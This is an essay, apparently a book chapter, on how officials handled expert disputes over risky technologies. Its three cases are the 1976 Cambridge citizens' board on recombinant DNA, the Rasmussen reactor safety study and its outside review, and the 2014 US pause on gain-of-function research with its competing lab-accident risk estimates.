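An official who cannot tell which experts to believe can ask ordinary citizens to hear both sides and recommend what to do. Such a panel has no stake in the research, but its members must judge arguments they cannot fully check. Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, tried this in 1976, when its city council had to decide whether to allow recombinant DNA experiments over which the universities' biologists disagreed.

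### How the dispute reached the council

Harvard wanted to renovate part of its Biological Laboratories for work at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment in the new federal guidelines. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*), and few people came. Harvard biologist Carroll Williams said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory, and his colleague Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected.

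Worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to a Harvard committee meeting about the plan. On June 8 a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The city manager had seen no need for the city to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue. But Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called a public hearing.

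Scheffler argues that local activists, especially Science for the People, turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health. This let the city council ban experiments that federal officials allowed, because Massachusetts cities could prohibit anything they judged likely to make residents ill.

### The hearings

The council met before overflow crowds on June 23 and July 7. MIT's film of the first hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the scientists' abbreviations.

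He also asked for an absolute guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist who supported the laboratory, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne said the chance was extraordinarily low, and Clem replied that this did not answer the question. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) includes recordings of these exchanges.

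Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, testified that people in the university's laboratories did get sick. He compared the federal guidelines to safety rules written by the tobacco industry. He also told the councillors that scientists should decide how to do an experiment, but that the people who paid for it and bore the risk should decide whether to do it.

Two councillors responded differently to the experts' disagreement. Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel laureates could not agree, he had to side with the objectors. This rule put the whole burden of proof on the researchers and would let a single eminent critic stop any technology. Clem concluded that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had come about. He objected that people with a stake in the research had written them. A layperson can check for such a conflict of interest, but finding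 one does not show how likely an accident is.

Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop nearly everything his department did. On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium instead. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), published that fall, reported that it applied only to P3 and P4 experiments. The group complained that less strictly contained work was continuing at both universities, and that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers for both sides at both hearings. The council later extended the moratorium twice, to about seven months.

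### Who sat on the board and how it worked

The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the partisans would have tried to win over the rest. He had also decided against a panel of scientists because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken sides.

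Accounts differ on the board's size because its membership changed. Sullivan appointed nine people, but the first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, the number Time reported in 1977. The figure of seven comes from accounts written about fifty years later.

The eight were four women and four men:

- a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who ran a business and became chairman
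- a former councillor who had led a health and hospitals committee
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a physician certified in infectious diseases
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University

The panel was not completely neutral or lay. According to Scheffler, Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People. The physician had the kind of expertise that the plasmid panel at Asilomar had lacked.

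Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He gave the members the federal guidelines and material from both sides, and allowed them to hire consultants and request laboratory plans. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Most accounts say they met twice a week for over four months. Science for the People wrote "biweekly", which probably also meant twice a week, since meetings held every two weeks would have lasted about 11 hours each.

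The witnesses included federal officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The board held open and closed sessions. It operated much like a jury, except that all its members helped decide which issues were still unresolved. On November 23 it held a debate that Craig Waddell's *Reasonableness Versus Rationality in the Construction and Justification of Science Policy Decisions* (1989) identifies as the turning point.

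The members delivered a unanimous report on December 21. They may have been less certain than that sounds, since one of them compared the final stage to jurors wearing one another out.

### What the board required

The board recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Vellucci tried once more for a total ban and lost. On February 7, 1977, the council voted 9–0 to turn almost all the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these main requirements:

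- Every institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider to represent the community.
- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level, the middle of the three federal grades.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their bacteria and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
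- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new city committee would review every proposal, inspect laboratories and let staff report violations.

The city banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It could fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories. It also required the buildings to be free of rodents and insects, after the Harvard biologist George Wald warned that the ants in the Biological Laboratories were impossible to get rid of.

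Unlike the federal guidelines, these rules covered privately funded experiments. The board also wanted the federal government to regulate industry and keep a registry of people who worked with recombinant DNA. Krimsky explained that a registry would make it possible to look for illnesses that took years to appear.

Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Ackermann, who had opposed the experiments a few months earlier, now called the research worthwhile and said that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

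### Could laypeople judge the dispute?

Science for the People concluded in 1977 that non-experts had shown they could judge experts. Krimsky agreed in comments printed with the article, writing that the board had noticed how many claims of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or extrapolation from a few results. He was praising his own board, but he was right about the evidence, because the Falmouth meeting and the polyoma results came only later.

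The best evidence of the board's competence is that it considered oversight as well as containment. It asked who would train the technicians, monitor their health and hear their complaints.

But some specialists had already noticed these problems. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. The chapter reported inadequate training, a lack of clean places to eat, and no occupational health services or system for enforcing safety rules. The board's conditions addressed many of these problems. The board seems to have done well because it listened to people whom federal rule-makers had largely ignored, and because it had no reason to protect the universities' procedures.

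The board also borrowed its EK2 requirement from a University of Michigan study. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes said the members wanted the requirement because officials might later move some P4 experiments down to P3. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the resulting rules would be safe even for P4 work. Hayes was right that officials would relax the guidelines, but later evidence on K-12 suggests the extra precaution was unnecessary.

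A less flattering explanation is that the side with the better presentation won. In a fiftieth-anniversary article, Cambridge Day reported that supporters of the research had the "more polished argument", but that the existing data favored them too. Scientists at both universities campaigned during the moratorium, setting up counters on the street and inviting council representatives into their laboratories. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who showed the board around, says in *From Controversy to Cure*, "I think we built a relationship."

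Levy's warning that skilled debaters can outshine experts applies to this kind of hearing. But debating skill does not explain the whole result. The opponents also had impressive advocates, including Wald, a Nobel laureate. And the board rejected assurances from Harvard and federal scientists that the national guidelines were more than adequate. If it had simply followed the more persuasive speakers, it would probably have adopted those guidelines unchanged.

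Waddell's study complicates both explanations. He found that biases and emotions inevitably influenced the members, but that the members justified their decisions almost entirely by appeals to reason. He does not think these influences made them incompetent, because he considers appeals to emotion and authority an essential part of reasonable decision-making. He wants decision-makers to admit to such appeals so that others can criticize them. This seems right, and it applies to experts too.

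The board may also have simply chosen a compromise. Science for the People doubted that any representative committee could have taken a position far from the middle with so much of the world watching. Allowing the research with a few more rules was the obvious option between a ban and the federal guidelines alone, and a board that had understood very little could still have chosen it. The fact that the decision looks sensible today is therefore weak evidence that laypeople can judge such disputes.

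The experts' reactions are somewhat better evidence. Wald and Meselson disagreed about the research, but both praised the board. Wald said it had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement", even though it had decided against him.

The case shows that laypeople can find weaknesses in how scientists propose to manage a risk, but not that they can estimate the risk itself. Scheffler describes the board as a citizens' court that wanted proof of safety beyond all reasonable doubt. Nobody could have offered such proof in 1976, so the members must have accepted less.

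The board also left out some of the largest questions. It wrote that philosophical issues, such as whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, were outside its charge, but insisted that scientists should not settle them alone. Science for the People regretted that the board had not examined ecological dangers or who would benefit from the technology. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, thinks the debate almost completely ignored bioterrorism.

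### Research and industry afterward

The moratorium delayed Harvard very little, because its P3 laboratories would not have been ready before May 1977. MIT already had some ready to use. The ordinance caused more trouble. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that it prohibited experiments the federal rules allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. Harvard never used the disputed laboratory for recombinant DNA. By the time it was finished, the federal government had relaxed its rules so much that the university turned the space into offices.

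When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it found that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules two years earlier. Biogen then did what few people had expected and helped the city write new ones. The firm accepted inspections and fees but objected to renewing its permit every year, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city might then close. The council passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed.

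Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighboring Somerville, which had no such rules. Ptashne, one of its founders, told residents that he would swallow anything the laboratory made, but this did not reassure them, and the firm gave up on the site. It met more opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the strict rules unexpectedly made Cambridge friendly to business and anchored the industry there. But the rules were probably not the main attraction. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted above all to be close to Harvard and MIT, and the industry also grew quickly in California under looser regulation. Cambridge's advantage over other cities near the two universities was that it had already settled its public dispute over the research.

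On June 4, 1982, one of the events Vellucci had worried about happened when a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president went out to sample water from nearby sewers. No known public health crisis has been linked to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. Altered bacteria could escape, as the critics had warned, but the supporters seem to have been right that such an escape would do little harm.

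Vellucci dropped his opposition once the companies began paying taxes, and he attended the opening of Biogen's new plant. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA. The city committee that the board proposed still oversees the work in Cambridge, where 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits.

In June 2026 actors recreated the first hearing in the same council chamber, and GBH News interviewed some of the people they were playing. Clem said that sending the question to a committee had slowed things down and stopped councillors from grandstanding. He and Sharp both credited the settled rules with bringing the industry to Cambridge. Both also made money from it, Clem as a property developer and Sharp as a co-founder of Biogen. King said the rules had not stopped his colleagues from becoming "millionaires and billionaires". He still thought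 the rules should have been stronger, but called them a step forward for public health and workers' safety.

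## An official probability study and its outside review: nuclear reactors

Officials can also try to end a dispute by commissioning specialists to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. A published figure lets people compare the danger with familiar ones, but they must take it on trust unless outsiders can check the calculation. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ordered such a study of reactor accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the study that October. Three years later a group of outside experts advised the NRC on how far to trust its results.

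People most feared a core melt. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt and release radioactive material if cooling fails. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst such accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

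By 1972 critics were challenging reactors' emergency cooling systems at long public hearings. Some AEC officials hoped a new study would prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history.

### Event trees and fault trees

The new study was a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. Its analysts drew diagrams called *event trees* and *fault trees*. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

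In a fault tree, analysts multiply probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one would be enough. For example, safety equipment might need one electrical supply to run it and another to control it. If each supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 in 1,000.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, includes a path to a core melt with three steps:

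1. The plant loses power from the electrical grid. This happens about 0.2 times per reactor-year, or once every five years.
2. The backup system that supplies water to carry off the heat also fails. The chance of this is 0.00015.
3. Nobody restores grid power within about an hour. The chance of this is 0.2.

Multiplying the three gives 0.000006, or about one core melt in 170,000 reactor-years.

As with the four-step accident that biologists feared, each probability has to take the earlier steps into account. When grid power is available, the backup water system has only a 0.00004 probability of failing. An analyst who used that figure in step 2 would have underestimated the accident's probability by a factor of almost four. Dependencies like this were the hardest part of the study, because a single fire, earthquake or manufacturing defect can disable several systems that look separate on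 a diagram. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### One in 20,000

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. About 60 people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4 million. They analyzed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980.

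Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year among 100 reactors. They thought this might be wrong by a factor of five either way. They concluded that most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity or the molten fuel would sink into the ground. Many people would die only if there were a large release and the wind carried it toward a city. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* multiplies a 5 in 1 million chance of a large release by a 1 in 1,000 chance of bad weather over a large population to get a worst-case probability of 5 in 1 billion.

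The 12-page summary compared these results with other dangers. It gave 100 reactors a 1 in a million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting an American population center. Airplane crashes that killed at least 100 people happened about every two years, while a reactor accident that deadly would happen once in 100,000 years.

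The meteorite comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident, as a footnote explained, so it left out most of the deaths. By the study's figures, an accident so severe that it would happen only once in a million reactor-years would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. The *Introductory Note* by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of nuclear power, lists the study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers.

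### The critics

The team received about 90 letters on its 1974 draft. Some critics thought the study made reactors look too safe, but the AEC's own regulatory staff, in a review now on the NRC's website, called it a "significant breakthrough" and thought it generally overestimated the probability of accidents.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). One of its complaints was about quality control, since a fault tree describes the plant in the drawings and workers may have built it differently. In a later critique of such studies, the group objected that analysts assumed aging did no damage, treated the steel vessel around the core as unbreakable, and expected workers to make far fewer mistakes than they did.

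The American Physical Society's position was less direct. In 1975 it sponsored its own study of reactor safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, which called for much more research to reduce the remaining uncertainties. Physics Today reprinted the summary and noted that the group had not reviewed Rasmussen's work, although Lewis later listed the society among the organizations that had commented on it.

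The critics could point to a real case after March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. They failed together partly because electrical cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. At the worst point, the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. Rasmussen's team had judged fires unimportant. After analyzing this one, they put the chance of a core melt from fire at about a fifth of the chance from all other causes, and kept their overall estimate.

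### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, held hearings on the study in 1976. The next year he asked the NRC to have a group that included critics write a new summary. The NRC refused to replace the summary but agreed to an independent review of the whole study, with Lewis as chair.

The review was not fully independent at the start, because Levine, who had run the original study, helped Lewis draft the group's instructions and choose its members. But they picked people who disagreed. The seven members included Herbert Kouts, who had directed the AEC's research on reactor safety; a manager from the electricity industry's research institute; and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had served on the Physical Society's study. The group worked for a year, and Lewis said that the commissioners never tried to influence them.

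Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They found errors in both directions, so they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. But they were certain that the team's uncertainty factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the right factor was.

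One calculation shows why the outside reviewers distrusted the stated precision. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred has a cause that makes all three fail, the chance is 1 in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion.

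Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd because rods can share a defect. An ordinary average of the two figures would have been about 500 times higher than the team's answer. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown system of a German reactor, where a badly cured plastic coating stopped all the new relays from opening. That one case in 659 reactor-years implied that shutdown systems failed four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

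The reviewers also criticized how the team had treated its critics. Many people had asked the team to label the graphs in the summary "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but it had not. One company told the reviewers that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and 34 remained in the final version. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even sympathetic experts had trouble following a calculation through it. The reviewers called the summary a "poor description" of the study, written in a soothing tone for the public when officials needed an account of the findings.

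Von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues on one point, which they recorded in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to a reactor well enough to be confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. In 1978, if no core had melted in 659 reactor-years, experience could show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 220 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate was about 90 times lower, and that difference came entirely from calculation.

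### What both sides could accept

Before the review, people had mostly defended or attacked the fault-tree method and the study's risk estimate together. Lewis and his colleagues judged them separately. Critics could no longer easily dismiss fault trees as worthless, because a panel that included critics had endorsed them, and defenders could no longer claim that the estimate was accurate to within a factor of five.

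Few people defended that claim. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was written at Science Applications, a company that had helped carry out the original study. It argued that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high, but also concluded that his error range was too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television program *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

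The method was still useful because it could rank dangers even when its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. At Surry, for example, two valves kept high-pressure water from the reactor out of weaker pipes. One could fail without anyone noticing, and if the other then broke, the pipes would burst outside the containment building. Rasmussen's team calculated that monthly tests would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. Doing so was worthwhile whether the true core-melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

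But the NRC had been slow to use the rankings. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine shutdowns that go wrong and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these dangers enough priority.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. In its account of the review, the NRC repeated the finding that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.

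### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators cut back the flow because misleading instrument readings led them to believe that the system held too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

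Rasmussen's team had described this kind of accident. Their event trees included a leak the size of a hole half an inch to two inches wide, followed by the failure of emergency cooling. They had calculated that such leaks were the largest cause of core melts in pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, and would melt a core about once in 50,000 reactor-years. They were also right that a core melt would not necessarily kill many people.

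They had paid much less attention to why emergency cooling might fail. Their fault trees included broken pumps, maintenance mistakes and operators who forgot a step. At Three Mile Island the pumps worked, but the operators reduced their flow because they misunderstood the accident. Lewis's group had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyze. But it had also thought the study probably underestimated how much operators would help, as they had at Browns Ferry.

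Neither group noticed a warning from September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. A year later, Lewis and his colleagues wrote that if events pointing to some overlooked type of accident had occurred, nobody had yet recognized them, except perhaps at Browns Ferry.

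### Comparing the estimate with the record

Rasmussen's figure implied only about a 3 percent chance of a core melt in the first 659 reactor-years, and the Three Mile Island accident came soon after that point. One early accident could be bad luck, but there is now much more operating experience, including the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactor cores melted. The table uses round numbers for power reactors and leaves out a few cases of limited fuel melting in early or unusual designs.

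| What is counted | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All reactors, counting each accident once | About 20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| All reactors, counting each melted core | About 20,000 | 1 | 5 |

The worldwide rate is therefore between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 7,000, or three to five times Rasmussen's estimate. If his estimate were exactly right, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 8 percent. If his estimate had been 12 times too high, as the Science Applications analysis suggested, there would probably have been no accidents.

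People dispute this comparison for several reasons. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. Three Mile Island was a partial melt, while the study allowed only for a total melt or none. But the team treated doubtful cases as total melts, so it seems fair to count it. Rasmussen's team also warned against applying the results to more than 100 reactors or for more than about five years, because they expected safety to improve. Owners did change their plants after Three Mile Island, so the average since the 1970s may overstate the risk from a reactor running today.

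Fukushima is the most telling case because it resembled the three-step example. The earthquake cut off grid power, the tsunami flooded the backup generators, and the destruction around the plant made it harder to restore power. One cause made all three steps likely, so multiplying the chances of ordinary breakdowns would have badly underestimated the danger. The study's conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk had not convinced Lewis's group, which had also listed tsunamis among the common causes that plants should guard against. To include earthquakes in a calculation, analysts need the probability of a rare earthquake at each site, and specialists disagree about those probabilities too.

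The worldwide rate still falls just within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team claimed. This is a better result than many critics would have expected, but it doesn't show that the team's confidence was justified. The control-rod calculation was arbitrary even if the total was roughly right, and nobody in 1975 could have known that the errors in each direction would partly cancel out.

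## A funding pause and a commissioned assessment: gain-of-function research

A government that pays for risky research can stop paying while experts study the danger. The pause prevents accidents in the meantime, but it helps to settle the dispute only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and hired a company to assess their risks and benefits. The company found that almost nobody had measured how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, whereas Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves when it studied nuclear reactors.

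In *Gain-of-Function Research*, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid (2016) defines this research as experiments that are intended, or can be expected, to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists usually do these experiments to learn how a virus might evolve, so that health officials can watch for dangerous changes and prepare vaccines. But the altered virus might escape by accident, or someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

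### Two influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different type of experiment. Both teams used ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza.

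Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The US government, which had funded the work, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the detailed methods. The next month, influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

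The board reviewed revised versions of both papers on March 29 and 30, 2012. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the methods only with people who needed them. The journals published both papers that year.

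Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the NIH that April that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits, without enough disinterested experts to challenge it. The committee that advised on the hydrogen bomb had made a similar mistake when it deliberated without hearing the weapon's leading advocates.

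One-sided testimony may partly explain why the board changed its mind, but it cannot be the only reason, because the members heard the same speakers on both papers and a third of them still voted against Fouchier's.

The board had mainly considered whether someone might misuse the results. Over the next two years the argument shifted toward accidents, partly because their risk seemed easier to estimate. Laboratories had at least some record of infected workers, while nobody had good data on the intentions of future terrorists.

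### One pandemic in 1,000 years or in 33 billion

In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used that record to estimate expected deaths. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control, and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

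They estimated the first factor from two sources. American laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest containment level, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with closely regulated pathogens. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours worked in its own BSL-3 laboratories, or about one for every 100 people working full-time for a year. For the second factor, they took a range of 5 to 60 percent from models of how influenza spreads.

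| Source of accident data | Chance of infection | Chance it spreads widely | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories handling regulated pathogens | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 5–60% | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year |
| The institute's own laboratories | 1% per worker-year | 5–60% | 0.05–0.6% per worker-year |

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. About 1.4 billion would die if a third of the world's 7 billion people caught a virus that killed 60 percent of those infected. With the same number of infections, 2 million deaths would mean a death rate of less than 0.1 percent.

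Selgelid quotes their result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower end combines the smallest death toll with the highest probability, 0.1 percent. Using the low figure for both would give 200 expected deaths. That is still more than the upper limit of 120 that Kent had objected to for the Brookhaven collider, and it is an estimate rather than an upper limit.

Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015. Starting from the same data, he calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

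This gap comes from different estimates of the chances of infection and spread, not of the number of deaths, because Fouchier's figure covers only how often a pandemic would start. Fouchier argued that the average record of BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his own, because none of the four reported infections had involved a virus and his staff took extra precautions, including vaccination against H5N1. A worker who still became infected could take antiviral drugs and go into isolation, making the virus less likely to spread.

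All of these points are reasonable, but getting from their estimate to his takes about seven tenfold reductions. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he did not have data to justify reductions of that size. Multiplying them also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, the same assumption that gave the reactor analysts 1 in a trillion for three control rods. One mistake can get past several safeguards. In 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was found to have unknowingly sent another laboratory a sample contaminated with H5N1. Vaccinating and isolating the first laboratory's workers would not have protected anyone at the second.

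The chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong matters more here than the figure he calculated. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000, and that if he is wrong, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, the lowest estimate Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. That is still far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, so an official who mostly believed Fouchier could reasonably worry much less than they did.

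The high estimate also has weaknesses, since it relies on only a few infections, and their consequences were mild. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives the wider American record for 2004 to 2010, when laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. But most of the infections were with bacteria that rarely pass between people, so they provide little evidence that the risk from influenza is either high or low.

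The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Fouchier estimated the risk at one unusually well-protected laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated it for an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory. The second question was more useful for setting policy, because critics feared that publishing the work would encourage less careful laboratories to imitate it.

Experts who agreed on the risk could still have disagreed about whether to fund the experiments. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical rules for medical experiments. They took it to mean that an experiment that endangers lives must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. They thought safer methods were available. If they were right, even a small risk would be hard to justify.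 Supporters of the ferret experiments believed the results would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature and develop vaccines sooner.

### The pause and the choice of relative risk

In 2014, US government laboratories had accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reported that 22 virologists had announced plans to extend the disputed research by making another bird flu, H7N9, transmissible through the air among mammals. Klotz and Sylvester pointed out that there were no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

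On October 17, 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It asked the biosecurity board to recommend a permanent policy. To inform the board, the NIH commissioned Selgelid's ethical analysis and hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting company, to assess the risks and benefits of such experiments.

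The NIH asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident, meaning how often one would happen. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of the company's analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), explained that they could provide only a relative measure because too much of the data was missing. Researchers could in principle have collected it.

An analyst can compare the risks of two viruses without some of the missing numbers. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is the chance that a worker becomes infected multiplied by the chance that the infection spreads. If the same people handle an altered virus and a natural one in the same laboratory, and are equally likely to infect themselves with either, the chance of infection cancels when the analyst divides one risk by the other. The result compares how likely the two viruses are to spread.

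Comparing relative risks can show which experiments add the most danger, much as analysts could use the reactor study's fault trees to rank failures, but it cannot show whether any experiment is safe enough. An altered virus that is ten times riskier than the natural one might be acceptable if the natural one almost never escapes, and unacceptable if the natural one escapes every few decades. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledged that the lack of absolute numbers left people arguing about how much risk was acceptable to begin with.

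Gryphon found that human error was the main source of risk, but it was also the largest gap in the data. In one scenario, a fan that removes contaminated air fails and someone responds wrongly to the alarm. The analysts estimated that the wrong response was about 30 times more likely than the fan failure. Earlier assessments had measured equipment failures in detail but had either left out human error or used a single rate for every kind of mistake.

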